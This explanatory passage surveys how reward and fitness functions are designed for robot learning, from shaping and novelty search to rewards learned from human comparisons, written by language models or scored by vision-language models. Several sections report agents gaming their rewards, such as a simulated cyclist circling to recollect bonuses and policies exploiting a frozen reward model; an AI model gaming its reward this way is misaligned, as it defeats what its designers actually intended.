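An aggregate score contains the least prior knowledge, but evolution often can't start with it. If no controller in the first generation reaches the lamp, all of them score zero and there is no basis for selecting among them. If a random controller has one chance in 10,000 of getting through a complicated arena, a population of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing even one success. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. It also affects reinforcement learning, since a policy gradient method doesn't change the policy when every return is zero.

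**Incremental tasks** are one remedy. The Sussex team used them to evolve the camera controller that distinguished a triangle from a rectangle. The score rewarded moving away from the wall opposite the target for the first 20 generations, approaching a single target for the next 20, and approaching one shape while avoiding the other for the last 20. The best controller from each stage supplied the starting population for the next. The designer has to find a workable order of steps, and Nelson and colleagues point out that for hard tasks nobody can guarantee that one exists.

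Giving points for every partial skill at once avoids this ordering, but Floreano warns that evolution may then settle on one of the easy skills and stop improving.

**Easier environments** let the designer use a simple score. In a simulation by Nakamura, a robot had to find a peg, pick it up and drop it outside the arena, and its score depended only on how quickly it finished. For the first 100 generations, the robot started with the peg already in its gripper. For the next 400 the peg was directly in front of it, and for the last 100 the robot started in a random place. Nolfi had earlier evolved almost the same behaviour with a very complicated score that allowed only one overall solution. Nolfi's robot collected pegs in over 90% of attempts, both in simulation and on a real Khepera, whereas Nakamura's was never built. The comparison still suggests that a sequence of starting positions can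 replace a detailed score, although the designer needs a similar understanding of the task to choose the sequence as to write the score.

A designer can also use **a temporary score**. Nelson and Grant evolved teams of robots that competed to find each other's goal in a maze. The program rewarded the distance travelled when no controller could win a game. Otherwise, it counted only wins, draws and losses.

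### Potential-based shaping

In reinforcement learning, the usual remedy is reward shaping, or adding extra rewards along the way. Carelessly chosen rewards can change what the robot learns. In a well-known case, an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the rewards again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer writes a potential function Φ(s), which estimates how promising each situation s is. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

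F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward, where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising situation usually earns points, and moving back costs points.

The proof depends on adding up the bonuses over a trial, discounted in the same way as the rewards. For three steps the sum is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a trial can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the robot started, so riding in circles earns no extra shaping reward overall. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy and doesn't change which policy is best.

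Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that, for simple learners that keep a table of values, shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the first guess at the value of each situation. A wrong guess doesn't change which policy is best, but the learner can take a long time to correct it.

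### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers the best possible policy but not how an agent learns it. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how potentials affect learning, using PPO on small grid worlds. In one world, the agent saw only nearby squares and had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the trial with no reward. The researchers compared a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest safe path. They also tested a simple bonus that rewarded reducing the straight-line distance but deducted nothing for increasing it. Each condition had ten runs, and the table shows the results for the wider of two fields of view.

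| Extra reward | Average final success | Runs that never learned | Early trials that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for progress only | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential clearly sped up learning, while the straight-line one made no reliable difference. With the progress bonus, the agent rarely died but never learned the task. It could earn about as much by moving back and forth between two squares as by reaching the goal.

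The extra deaths follow from the rule that the potential must be zero wherever a trial can end. In this experiment the potential was negative everywhere else, starting at −1. Stepping into lava halfway to the goal therefore raised the potential to zero and earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole trial, the bonuses add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, so they do not favor dying once an agent is fully trained. But an agent that is still learning responds to the bonus from each step, and on a physical robot each of those early deaths could be a crash.

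Khabibullaev and Dandekar also found a failure they couldn't explain. In a version with walls instead of lava and a narrower field of view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, although all ten runs without shaping learned. They suspected the small bonus the agent received at every step for being far from the goal, but shifting the potential to turn this bonus into a penalty still left two of ten runs stuck.

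The potential that worked best also required a complete map, which the agent never saw. A designer with such a map already knows the shortest route. Shaping leaves the optimal behavior unchanged, so it does not correct a wrong task reward.

The gains may be smaller on complex robots. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that on a humanoid the method barely sped up learning compared with ordinary shaping, but was much less sensitive to a badly chosen bonus size. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision language model to help supply the potential, which keeps the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its rewards, written by a language model, have no such guarantee because nothing forces them into the potential form.

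### Searching for new behaviour instead of a goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search removes the objective and rewards a controller for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that summarises what the robot did, such as its final position in a maze. The computer compares each controller's description with its nearest neighbours in the population and in an archive of earlier behaviours. Controllers that are farther from their neighbours have more offspring.

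Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016) explain in *Evolutionary Robotics* why novelty search can help. If walls block the direct route, a score for closeness to the goal favours robots that drive into the nearest dead end. Novelty search stops rewarding the dead end once a few robots have been there. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on a difficult maze. Evolution with the distance score solved it in three runs, and novelty search in 39.

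Quality-diversity methods look for many different behaviours and improve each one, because a novel behaviour isn't necessarily a good one. MAP-Elites, a widely used example, divides the range of possible behaviour descriptions into cells and keeps the best controller found for each cell. For Carbot, the designer could describe behaviour by average speed and the share of time spent turning, with ten levels of each. This would give up to 100 different ways of reaching the lamp.

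Such a collection is useful when a robot breaks. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites in simulation to build a map of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot, described by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. If damage lowers the robot's performance below a set threshold, the robot tries a promising gait from the map, updates its predictions and repeats until a gait works well enough. In their 2015 experiments, the real robot found a working gait in less than two minutes without diagnosing the damage. MAP-Elites still needed a score for walking speed to decide which gait to keep in each cell of the map.

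The main objection to both methods is that the designer still has to choose which differences count, and that takes some knowledge of the task. The designer is only spared from saying which behaviour is better. Describing each robot by its final position worked in the maze because the task was to reach a position. If the description had been the robot's average wheel speed, novelty search would have collected fast and slow robots, whether or not they explored the maze.

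One reply is to learn the behaviour description from data. AURORA (Cully, 2019) trains a neural network to compress a recording of each trial into a few numbers, which serve as the description, and retrains the network as the robot produces new behaviours. The designer doesn't have to name the relevant features in advance, which answers much of the objection. But a person still decides what to record and how far to compress it, and the network keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the recordings. If a moving shadow accounts for most of the change in a camera image, the method may collect behaviours that differ mainly in their shadows.

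### Has the design work moved into the score?

Godzik and colleagues argued in 2003 that evolutionary robotics had moved the designer's difficulty from the inside of the controller to the fitness function. Researchers were now writing special fitness functions, often a sequence of them. Their example was a robot that had to learn whether a light marked a reward. The experimenters had left the controller's structure entirely to evolution, but they had to give more credit for approaching the light than for avoiding it, because otherwise evolution could not break the symmetry between the two.

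Several experiments in the 2008 survey support this view. In one, Jakobi evolved an eight-legged robot using a score that prescribed one movement for each of four situations: a clear path, an object on the left, an object on the right, and a collision. Nelson and colleagues say that this amounts to programming the robot "in a roundabout way".

But the argument does not hold for every task. For each of the common tasks in the survey, at least one experiment on a real robot had succeeded with an aggregate score or one that contained little prior knowledge. Gomi and Ide evolved walking with a score that combined leg movements, motor current, balance and contact between belly and floor. Earon and colleagues scored a six-legged robot only on the distance it walked on a treadmill, and had a working gait after 23 generations. Chernova and Veloso scored Sony's robot dog on average speed alone and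 got gaits 20% faster than the best hand-tuned ones. None of these designers wrote the controller or described the gait in the score, although people had already parameterised the robot dog's gait and evolution only had to set 12 numbers.

These tasks are easy to measure, and a random controller has a fair chance of moving the robot at least a little. The most complex behaviours in the survey combined only three or four simpler ones, and researchers rarely publish failures, so published results probably make bare scores look more dependable than they are. Robots with harder-to-control bodies can still need a more detailed score, as Pagliuca and colleagues' humanoid did.

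Godzik and colleagues also tested putting some human knowledge back into the controller, using a harder version of the battery experiment. They gave evolution four ready-made behaviours (avoiding obstacles, following light, sweeping the area and stopping), and it evolved a supervisor to switch between them. The ready-made behaviours made learning more reliable. The best type of supervisor averaged 6,442 points, while networks that set the wheel speeds directly averaged 6,044 and varied about ten times as much between runs. But the designers had misjudged which behaviours the robot would need, as the supervisors never used area sweeping and hardly ever used light following. Instead, the robot found the charger by spinning with the "stop" behaviour until it faced the lamp, then driving there with obstacle avoidance.

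## Scores learned from people or supplied by a model

Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to score with a formula. A designer can measure how far a robot has walked, but has no obvious formula for how clean a table is or how well an egg is scrambled. The designer can instead fit a reward function to people's judgements, have a language model write one, or have a model trained on images and text score the robot's camera recordings. These methods reduce the work of writing scores, but they still need people for other things.

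### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on rewards learned from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Meanwhile, the robot is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward, and its attempts supply new clips for the person to compare.

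The reward model assigns a number to each time step, and R is the sum of these numbers over a clip. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the sums for two clips into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose clip 1 shows Carbot stuck against a wall close to the lamp, and clip 2 shows it driving around the wall. The untrained reward model gives the clips total rewards of 2 and 1, so it predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. The person picks clip 2. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. If the person had picked clip 1, the loss would have been 0.31.

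To reduce the loss, training lowers the first total and raises the second, both in proportion to the 0.73 placed on the wrong clip. With a step size of 0.5, the totals become 1.63 and 1.37, and the predicted preference for clip 1 falls to 0.57. In practice the algorithm changes the network's connections rather than the totals directly, so the scores of similar clips change too. A few hundred answers can therefore shape the reward for very many time steps.

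People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. This assumption doesn't account for consistent bias, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, points out that its version of the formula doesn't correct for it either. If raters always favour fast movement, the reward model will learn to score it higher.

### How many comparisons it takes

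In the 2017 experiments, training with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated control tasks. Most comparisons took a person three to five seconds, so 700 took about an hour or less. With 900 comparisons, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. These results are encouraging but limited, because each of the eight tasks had only one training run with human answers, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of them.

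On a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than answers from a program that knew the true reward. Christiano and colleagues think this was because they had told the raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The designers had therefore given their hint through the raters' instructions instead of the reward function. They also removed the usual penalty for strong motor commands, because raters can't see motor forces in a video. On a physical robot, where such forces cause wear, a designer would probably have to write that penalty by hand.

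Recent methods need fewer human answers because a model handles the easy comparisons. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use a model that measures how well images match a written task. When the model is uncertain, their system asks an "oracle", a trusted source of answers. The system asked up to 80% fewer questions than earlier methods, and up to 90% fewer when the model applied what it had learned to other tasks.

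Many studies use a program as the oracle, and training on people's answers doesn't always work as well. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on recorded data from simulated robots. Policies trained on human answers scored 75.5 on average, against 78.6 with the program's answers. The largest gap was on a walking task, where policies scored 90.8 with human answers and 108.1 with the program's.

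Preference learning replaces the written reward with a short task description and many human judgments about which of two clips shows better behavior. The raters don't need to know robotics, but a designer still has to build the training environment and decide what the clips show.

### Reward code written by a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed reward functions by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not the best possible. Eureka automates this process with GPT-4.

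The search starts by giving GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can sense and do. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as short programs. PPO trains a policy with each of them in simulation, and a fitness function scores the trained policies. GPT-4 then receives the best program and values showing how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions. One search has five rounds, so it needs 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task.

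In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a given orientation. GPT-4 made the orientation reward stricter, rewrote the term for the distance between fingertips and object, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. It based such revisions on figures for each part of the reward. When it was given only the overall fitness score, average performance fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks used for this test.

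Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with reward functions written by the experts who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. But the 83% appears to include ties, because in their breakdown Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The comparison also favoured Eureka in that it could try hundreds of programs against the same measure that decided the final result, while the experts' rewards stayed fixed. However, people had tuned the PPO settings for the experts' rewards. The result is still impressive, especially for robot hands, but it covers only simulated robots.

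Running the same search on hardware would be slow. If each training run took 28 hours, like the two million steps in Godin-Dubois and colleagues' experiment, 80 runs on one robot would take 93 days, not counting time for resets. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a faster alternative in which a language model rewrites the controller itself after a single trial, though peak performance is lower on some tasks. It also notes that Eureka's successor, DrEureka, automatically chooses random variations in the simulator that help a policy work on a real robot.

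### Who writes the measure of success?

Eureka's fitness functions came with the benchmarks, so people had already decided how to measure success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine a reward but can't define good performance. The criticism seems right, and the limitation matters most for tasks such as walking naturally, where good performance is hard to define. For opening a door, checking whether the door opened may be enough.

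Ma and colleagues also replaced the measure with written comments from a person. The person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. A large majority of 20 test participants preferred the new policy to the one from the original search. The new policy ran a little more slowly but had a steadier gait.

Later systems have mostly improved the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree and explores the promising branches, but still uses the benchmark's own measure, such as forward speed for a four-legged robot. *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier reward programs. Eurekaverse applies a similar cycle to training environments instead of rewards.

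Other systems also leave the measure to the model. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) describes CARD, in which the language model judges whether the learned behaviour matches the intended task. In a Eureka-style experiment in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra builds the training environment and the evaluator before it writes any rewards. It then compares the trained candidates and decides how to revise them. The search covers only two rounds of two candidates. The designer no longer has to supply a measure, but the process still needs an independent evaluator because the model writes both the reward and the test.

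### Scoring camera recordings

A reward program can read the exact position of a drawer from a simulator, but on a physical robot it often has only camera images. A vision-language model accepts both images and text, so it can score how well a recording matches a written instruction.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model rated the outcome from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers' own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model, was off by 0.691 points, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, was off by 0.906. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

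Training a reward model requires examples of failure, but most public robot recordings show successes. To train their reward model, RoboReward, Lee and colleagues therefore created failures by pairing successful videos with different instructions. For example, they labeled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short to show partial progress. Training a smaller version of RoboReward without these artificial failures raised its error from 0.845 to 1.450.

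A person accepted or rejected every rating in the test set, but only after seeing an explanation from GPT-5 mini, which had also helped to produce and check the ratings. This may have biased the results in GPT-5 mini's favor. The 1,000 recordings from a project called RoboArena are a cleaner test because human evaluators originally scored them. On those recordings, RoboReward's error was 0.768 and GPT-5 mini's was 0.862. RoboReward's error also varied widely between sources, from 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks to 1.39 on a set with two arms.

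Lee and colleagues then used the ratings to train a real robot arm by reinforcement learning on two tasks that were new to the reward models. The table shows the success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

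RoboReward clearly helped, but its gap to the human reward is uncertain because 50% and 75% are only 10 and 15 successes out of 20 trials. Gemini's ratings included some basic errors. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. Rewards like these train a robot to repeat failed attempts. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe the recording of the failed attempt, it answered that the gripper had grasped the handle and pulled.

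### Using time as a label

Human ratings are expensive, so Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained their models on the order of frames in a recording. A frame 70% of the way through a successful attempt is labelled as 70% progress. This requires no manual ratings of progress, but the labels can be misleading. If the robot's operator pauses for five seconds, the label keeps rising even though the task hasn't advanced.

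The progress model chose the exact label, out of 11 levels, 13.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% before this training and about 9% for random guessing. It came within two levels 50.6% of the time, up from 42.0% before the training. A separate model that judged whether a task was complete was right about 69% of the time, with or without the extra training. Wu and colleagues don't report accuracy against human ratings of progress.

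In simulation, reinforcement learning with the progress model raised success from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% using the simulator's own reward. Each figure comes from one trained policy, and results varied by two or three points between evaluations, so this is weak evidence of a gain. In the same set-up, RoboReward lowered success to 53.4%, but Wu and colleagues used it to give a score every ten steps, whereas Lee and colleagues had built it to rate complete attempts.

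The tests on real robots used imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. The robot made 60 attempts at each task, the model scored them, and the robot then learned to imitate the best ones. The table shows success rates over 60 trials, including the rates when the base model, Qwen3-VL, did the scoring without extra training.

| Task | Before | Scored by Qwen3-VL | Scored by Large Reward Model |
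|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe in bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can on cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The specialised model improved the robot's performance on all four tasks. The general one did best on the tissue task but made the robot much worse at opening the drawer. A designer who uses a general model therefore can't assume that a good result on one task will carry over to another.

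### Scores from the robot's own network

A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model already has a network that processes its camera images. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose to reuse it for scoring. The network's visual part turns the last image of each successful demonstration into a list of numbers. After a new attempt, a program measures the squared distance d between the new list and the nearest stored ones, and computes the score as

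s = exp(−d/τ)

The designer sets τ, which controls how quickly the score falls with distance. If τ is 0.2, a distance of 0.1 gives a score of 0.61 and a distance of 0.4 gives 0.14. People still supply the demonstrations and labelled failures to check the scores against.

Schaffer and colleagues have not yet measured the accuracy of these scores or trained a robot with them. Their robot arm, which learned from 245 demonstrations, put a cube in a container in 28 of 50 trials. They plan to test whether the score differs between a cube inside the container and one still held above it, since the two may look very similar on camera.

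There is some evidence that the necessary information is present. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reports that a simple readout of several such networks can recover a signal related to success, even among attempts at the same task with the same elapsed time. In simulation, the signal also helped to choose between possible actions without any change to the policy. It is still far from a dependable reward on a physical robot.

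A more established approach is to record whether each attempt succeeded and train a network to turn that label into a score for every moment of the attempt. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that learns from experience this way. The model loses one point at every step until it succeeds, and many points if it fails. A value function then provides the scores by learning to predict how many steps remain until success.

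### Advice instead of a score

In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to give instructions instead of points. They found that robot policies often stall in the middle of a long task even though they can perform each part separately. For example, a robot that should heat a mug may pick it up and then do nothing useful. Once a policy had stalled, 97% of further attempts with the same instruction made no progress over the next 320 steps.

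In CoachSI, the vision-language model repeatedly uses the camera images to pick the next step from a list. The robot receives that step as its new instruction but produces all the movements itself. The system keeps the successful attempts, replaces their step-by-step instructions with the original task, and trains the policy on the result. The policy then has to do the whole task without the vision-language model.

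Tao and colleagues tested this on 18 long kitchen tasks in simulation, with 1,080 attempts for each version of the policy. The success rate without a coach rose from 47.4% to 56.8% after training with a coach that saw only images, and to 59.3% when the coach received a text description of the robot and objects instead. The same amount of extra data from human demonstrations gave 49.4%, and data from the robot's own uncoached successes gave 51.9%.

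Keeping the image-based coach during the test lowered success to 41.9%, because it also interrupted attempts that would have succeeded. These interruptions do less harm during training because the system discards failed attempts. CoachSI removes the operator's corrections during practice, but it still needs a way to judge which attempts succeeded. The simulator provides this here, but on a physical robot a person or a success detector would have to do it. People also supplied the demonstrations that made up 80% of the training samples, and the system needs a list of possible next steps for every task.

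### Does a borrowed model remove human judgement?

These models mostly store human judgement so that a robot can use it many times. This is obvious for a reward model fitted to comparisons. RoboReward learned from human scores for some recordings, and it treated demonstrations as perfect because a person or an expert policy had produced them. Large Reward Models learned from the pace at which people and robots completed recorded tasks. Both systems were built on general-purpose models already trained on large collections of images and text, so it is hard to trace whose standards their scores reflect.

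Stored judgements can go out of date as the robot's behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues tested a version that collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of the task, and policies found odd ways to score well, so the researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the robot learns. A frozen vision-language model has the same weakness if the robot starts behaving in ways that the model's training data didn't cover.

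Eureka is a partial exception. Many of its rewards had little in common with the experts' rewards, and a few even tended to go down when the experts' went up, yet led to much better performance. GPT-4 was therefore doing more than repeating known formulas for these tasks. It made many of the decisions about how to guide a robot towards a goal, but people still decided how to measure whether the robot reached it.

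Existing reward models save the most work when people would otherwise have to judge every attempt. Before relying on one, a designer can have people rate a sample of the robot's own attempts and compare their ratings with the model's. In Lee and colleagues' simulated experiments, reward models with smaller errors on such a test generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Rating a sample takes far less labour than rating every training attempt, but the sample has to include the failures that the robot actually makes.

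## Reinforcement learning on real robots: resets, success checks and takeovers

Practice on a physical robot usually stops between attempts until a person has reset the scene. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues argued in *Leave no Trace* (2017) that waiting for resets limits learning on many real tasks more than robots' slow data collection does. The person may also have to judge whether each attempt succeeded and take over before the robot breaks something. Zhou and colleagues write that a failed physical trial can damage hardware or hurt people nearby, so it isn't always acceptable to let a robot learn from its mistakes.

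*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) named three ways for people to teach a robot: demonstrating the task, intervening, and evaluating the result. Resetting the scene isn't one of them. It takes time, but the robot learns nothing about the task from it, so it is an obvious job to automate.

Leaving out resets altogether doesn't work. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot that had to catch a ball in a cup. Once the robot had caught the ball, it could earn the maximum reward by keeping it in the cup, so it stopped practising and never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup.

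### Learning to undo the task

Eysenbach and colleagues trained a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to restore the starting state. As a safety check before each forward action, the reset policy's value function estimated how well a reset would go afterwards. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. With a threshold of 0.4, the program would block an action with an estimate of 0.3 and hand control to the reset policy. The program called for a manual reset only after several failed reset attempts.

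In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. An arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as with ordinary training, and a running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many. All these experiments were simulated. The estimates were least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a safety check matters most, so the researchers trained several value networks and compared their estimates.

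In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained a real robot arm from camera images, using a forward policy that does the task and a backward policy that undoes it. Their system, MEDAL++, starts with a few human demonstrations of both. The backward policy is trained to return to any situation from the demonstrations, so the forward policy practises from many points in the task.

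MEDAL++ also learns its own reward by training a classifier to distinguish the last images of the demonstrations from images of the robot's attempts. If the classifier gives an image a probability C of showing the goal, the reward is −log(1 − C), which is 0.69 when C is 0.5 and 2.30 when C is 0.9. The classifier keeps training on new attempts, labelled as failures, so it is less likely to mistake the same image for the goal again. On four tasks, including hanging a cloth on a hook and inserting a peg, practice improved success by 30 to 70% over imitation alone. The person's work moved to the start of the process and included demonstrating how to undo each task.

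### A second robot as the attendant

Undoing the task does little to reset a humanoid that has fallen over. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used an industrial arm as the attendant. The arm holds a 56 cm, 3.4 kg humanoid by four elastic ropes while the humanoid walks on a treadmill. When a force sensor on the arm and the humanoid's tilt show that it is falling, the arm lifts it back up for the next attempt. During training, the arm gradually lowers its grip by 2 cm until it provides almost no support.

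The arm and treadmill also help to measure the reward. A program adjusts the treadmill to keep the humanoid upright and in place, so the belt speed v approximates its walking speed. The reward is

r = exp(−100(v − v*)²)

where v* is the target speed. For a target of 0.15 metres per second, the humanoid earns 0.78 at 0.10 metres per second and 0.11 when it stands still.

A humanoid robot doubled its walking speed after 20 minutes of real-world practice, starting from a policy trained in simulation. The algorithm kept the policy's network fixed and adjusted only a few inputs describing the expected physics. In a second experiment, the humanoid learned from scratch to swing on ropes within 15 minutes.

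Hu and colleagues expect the method to work for full-sized humanoids because some industrial arms can lift 600 kg. But they chose a small robot partly because it could train unattended without damaging itself or its surroundings, an advantage a heavy robot would not have. The designer also has to program the arm, the treadmill and the rules for detecting a fall. In systems such as ENPIRE, coding agents help run experiments.

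### FIND: practising whatever the scene allows

In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether a robot needs to restore the scene. Objects can land in such awkward positions that putting them back is harder than the original task. A robot that could always put them back might already have most of the skills it was supposed to learn. Their system, FIND, starts each attempt with the scene as the previous attempt left it. It builds on work by Abhishek Gupta and colleagues, who chose tasks so that the end of one could serve as the start of another.

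The robot is a single arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. Its eight tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, 400 in all, and the researchers used them to fine-tune π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model. FIND then repeats four steps.

**Choosing a task.** A vision-language model looks at the table and picks out the tasks that are currently possible. For each task i, a program keeps the results of the last 20 attempts and computes the success rate p̂ᵢ. The task gets the weight

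wᵢ = max(ε, 1 − p̂ᵢ)

and the program divides each weight by the total for all possible tasks to get the chance of picking it. The small minimum ε keeps mastered tasks in rotation, so that the system can notice if the robot gets worse at them.

Suppose the robot could take a cube out of the bowl, open the drawer or take the mug off its tree, with recent success rates of 90%, 60% and 50%. The weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the chances of practising each task are 10%, 40% and 50%. If the robot opens the drawer, it can then practise closing it instead of opening it. With a success rate of 95% for closing, the chances become 15% for the cube, 8% for the drawer and 77% for the mug.

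**Attempting it.** The fine-tuned model stays frozen and proposes each movement. A small second network, trained by reinforcement learning, suggests a correction:

action = base action + α × correction

The correction is zero at the start of training, and the designer sets α to limit its size. A critic estimates the value of the movement with and without the correction. The robot uses the correction only if the critic predicts a large enough benefit, and otherwise follows the original model.

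The vision-language model decides whether the robot succeeded by comparing pictures of the table from before and after the attempt. A single picture of a closed drawer could not show whether the robot had just closed it.

The verdict on each attempt becomes the reward, 1 or 0, and also updates the task's success rate. A false "success" therefore rewards a failed movement and makes the robot practise that task less.

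### How much help FIND needed

People judged the policies in separate tests, with 20 attempts per task for each of five training runs. Average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. Removing either the weighted choice of tasks or the critic's check on corrections made the improvement much smaller. The gain is substantial for practice without human reward labels, but the robot still failed more than a quarter of the time.

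In one representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours and a person had to intervene 30 times, which is five times per hour or once every 15.2 attempts. In 21 cases an object had fallen into an awkward position, in seven the robot couldn't separate objects, and in two an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so somebody had to stay nearby despite having nothing to do most of the time.

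The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no errors on 100 pairs of pictures labelled by people, while the other four models tested were wrong in 2 to 5% of cases. With only 100 pairs, its true error rate could still be up to about 3%, or around 14 wrong verdicts in 456 attempts. The average success rate at the end of training was 70.4% with this judge and 71.9% with human judges, so there is no sign that it was too generous. Yes-or-no questions about eight familiar tasks are also easier than the five-point ratings on which vision-language models made larger errors. GPT-5.6 Terra was wrong in 4% of cases when choosing a possible task.

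FIND depends heavily on a library of eight tasks that people chose. They also specified when each task is possible and made sure that the tasks could undo one another. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not extend to tasks that leave nothing useful to do next. A robot that cracks eggs, for example, would soon need somebody to bring more. The original model must also have some skill at every task, because the second network only makes small corrections.

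### The case for keeping a person at the controls

Other researchers have tried using the attendant to help teach the robot. In a takeover, the attendant briefly steers the robot, and the learning algorithm uses the recorded movements as examples. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a system called HIL-SERL around this idea.

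The operator first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure to train a success detector, which is more than 95% accurate. They then give 20 to 30 demonstrations. During practice, the operator watches with a 3D mouse in hand and can take over from the robot at any time. Each update draws half its data from a store of human movements and half from a store of everything that happens during practice, so a few human corrections can strongly influence the policy.

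The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, a method that imitates the operator's corrections and doesn't use the reward. Both had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of takeovers. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
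| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

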